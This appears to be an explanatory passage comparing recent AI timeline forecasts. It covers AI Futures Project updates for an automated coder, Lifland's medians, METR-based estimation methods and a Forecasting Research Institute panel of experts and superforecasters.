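The dates moved forward again in April 2026, when AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's forward by a similar amount. Lifland's AXRP interview came out in August, but he recorded it before the update, so his figures there are out of date. An automated coder is also an easier target than the old superhuman coder, because the AI doesn't have to be 30 times faster than human software engineers. A company has an automated coder once it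 would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecaster and date | Target | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI better than top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | Automated coder | 2032 |
| Lifland, early 2026 | AI better than top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks | 2035 |
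| Lifland, early 2026 | Superintelligence | 2036 |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it arrives before 2100 |
| Superforecasters, April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if it arrives before 2100 |

(Lifland's medians for the coder and for expert-level AI are three years apart, but his median for the gap between them is only 15 months. Medians don't add up when the forecasts have long tails.)

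The group's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), made the dates slightly earlier again. It combines three ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive, rather than relying only on METR's time horizons as before. One of them uses "uplift", or how much AI speeds up the people who work with it. This is a sensible response to METR's 16-hour limit, but uplift is hard to measure too. METR has found that people no longer want to work without AI, so there is nobody to compare AI users with. The update also allows for the time it takes to train a new model before a software improvement takes effect, which makes a very fast explosion less likely. It states that all the dates assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they aren't predictions of what will happen if governments or companies slow it down.

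The same update finds that the world is moving at about 70 to 90% of the speed that AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, AI fully automates coding about two years after AI 2027's publication. At the slower pace, this would take 27 to 34 months, until some time between the summer of 2027 and early 2028. But most of the scenario's acceleration comes later, so the fairly close match in its first year is weak evidence that research will speed up as it describes.

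The longer forecasts from Epoch's former staff are older. Erdil and Besiroglu's forecast of "2045+", reported by the Dwarkesh Podcast, and Barnett's forecast of 10 to 15 years both date from spring 2025. AI revenue has grown since then, and that growth would bring Erdil's curve forward by about a decade.

The last two rows of the table show results from a Forecasting Research Institute panel, published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events in general. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the years in the table apply only if that happens. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would make the medians later.

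Lifland's date is 15 years earlier than this panel's even though his standard is stricter, since AI has to beat the top experts and not just the 90th percentile. Definitions therefore can't explain the gap. His assumption that nothing slows development down must explain some of it, but probably not most. The institute has also found that AI's recent benchmark results are well ahead of what its median expert expected. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though how much earlier again depends on how well benchmarks measure the ability to do real work.
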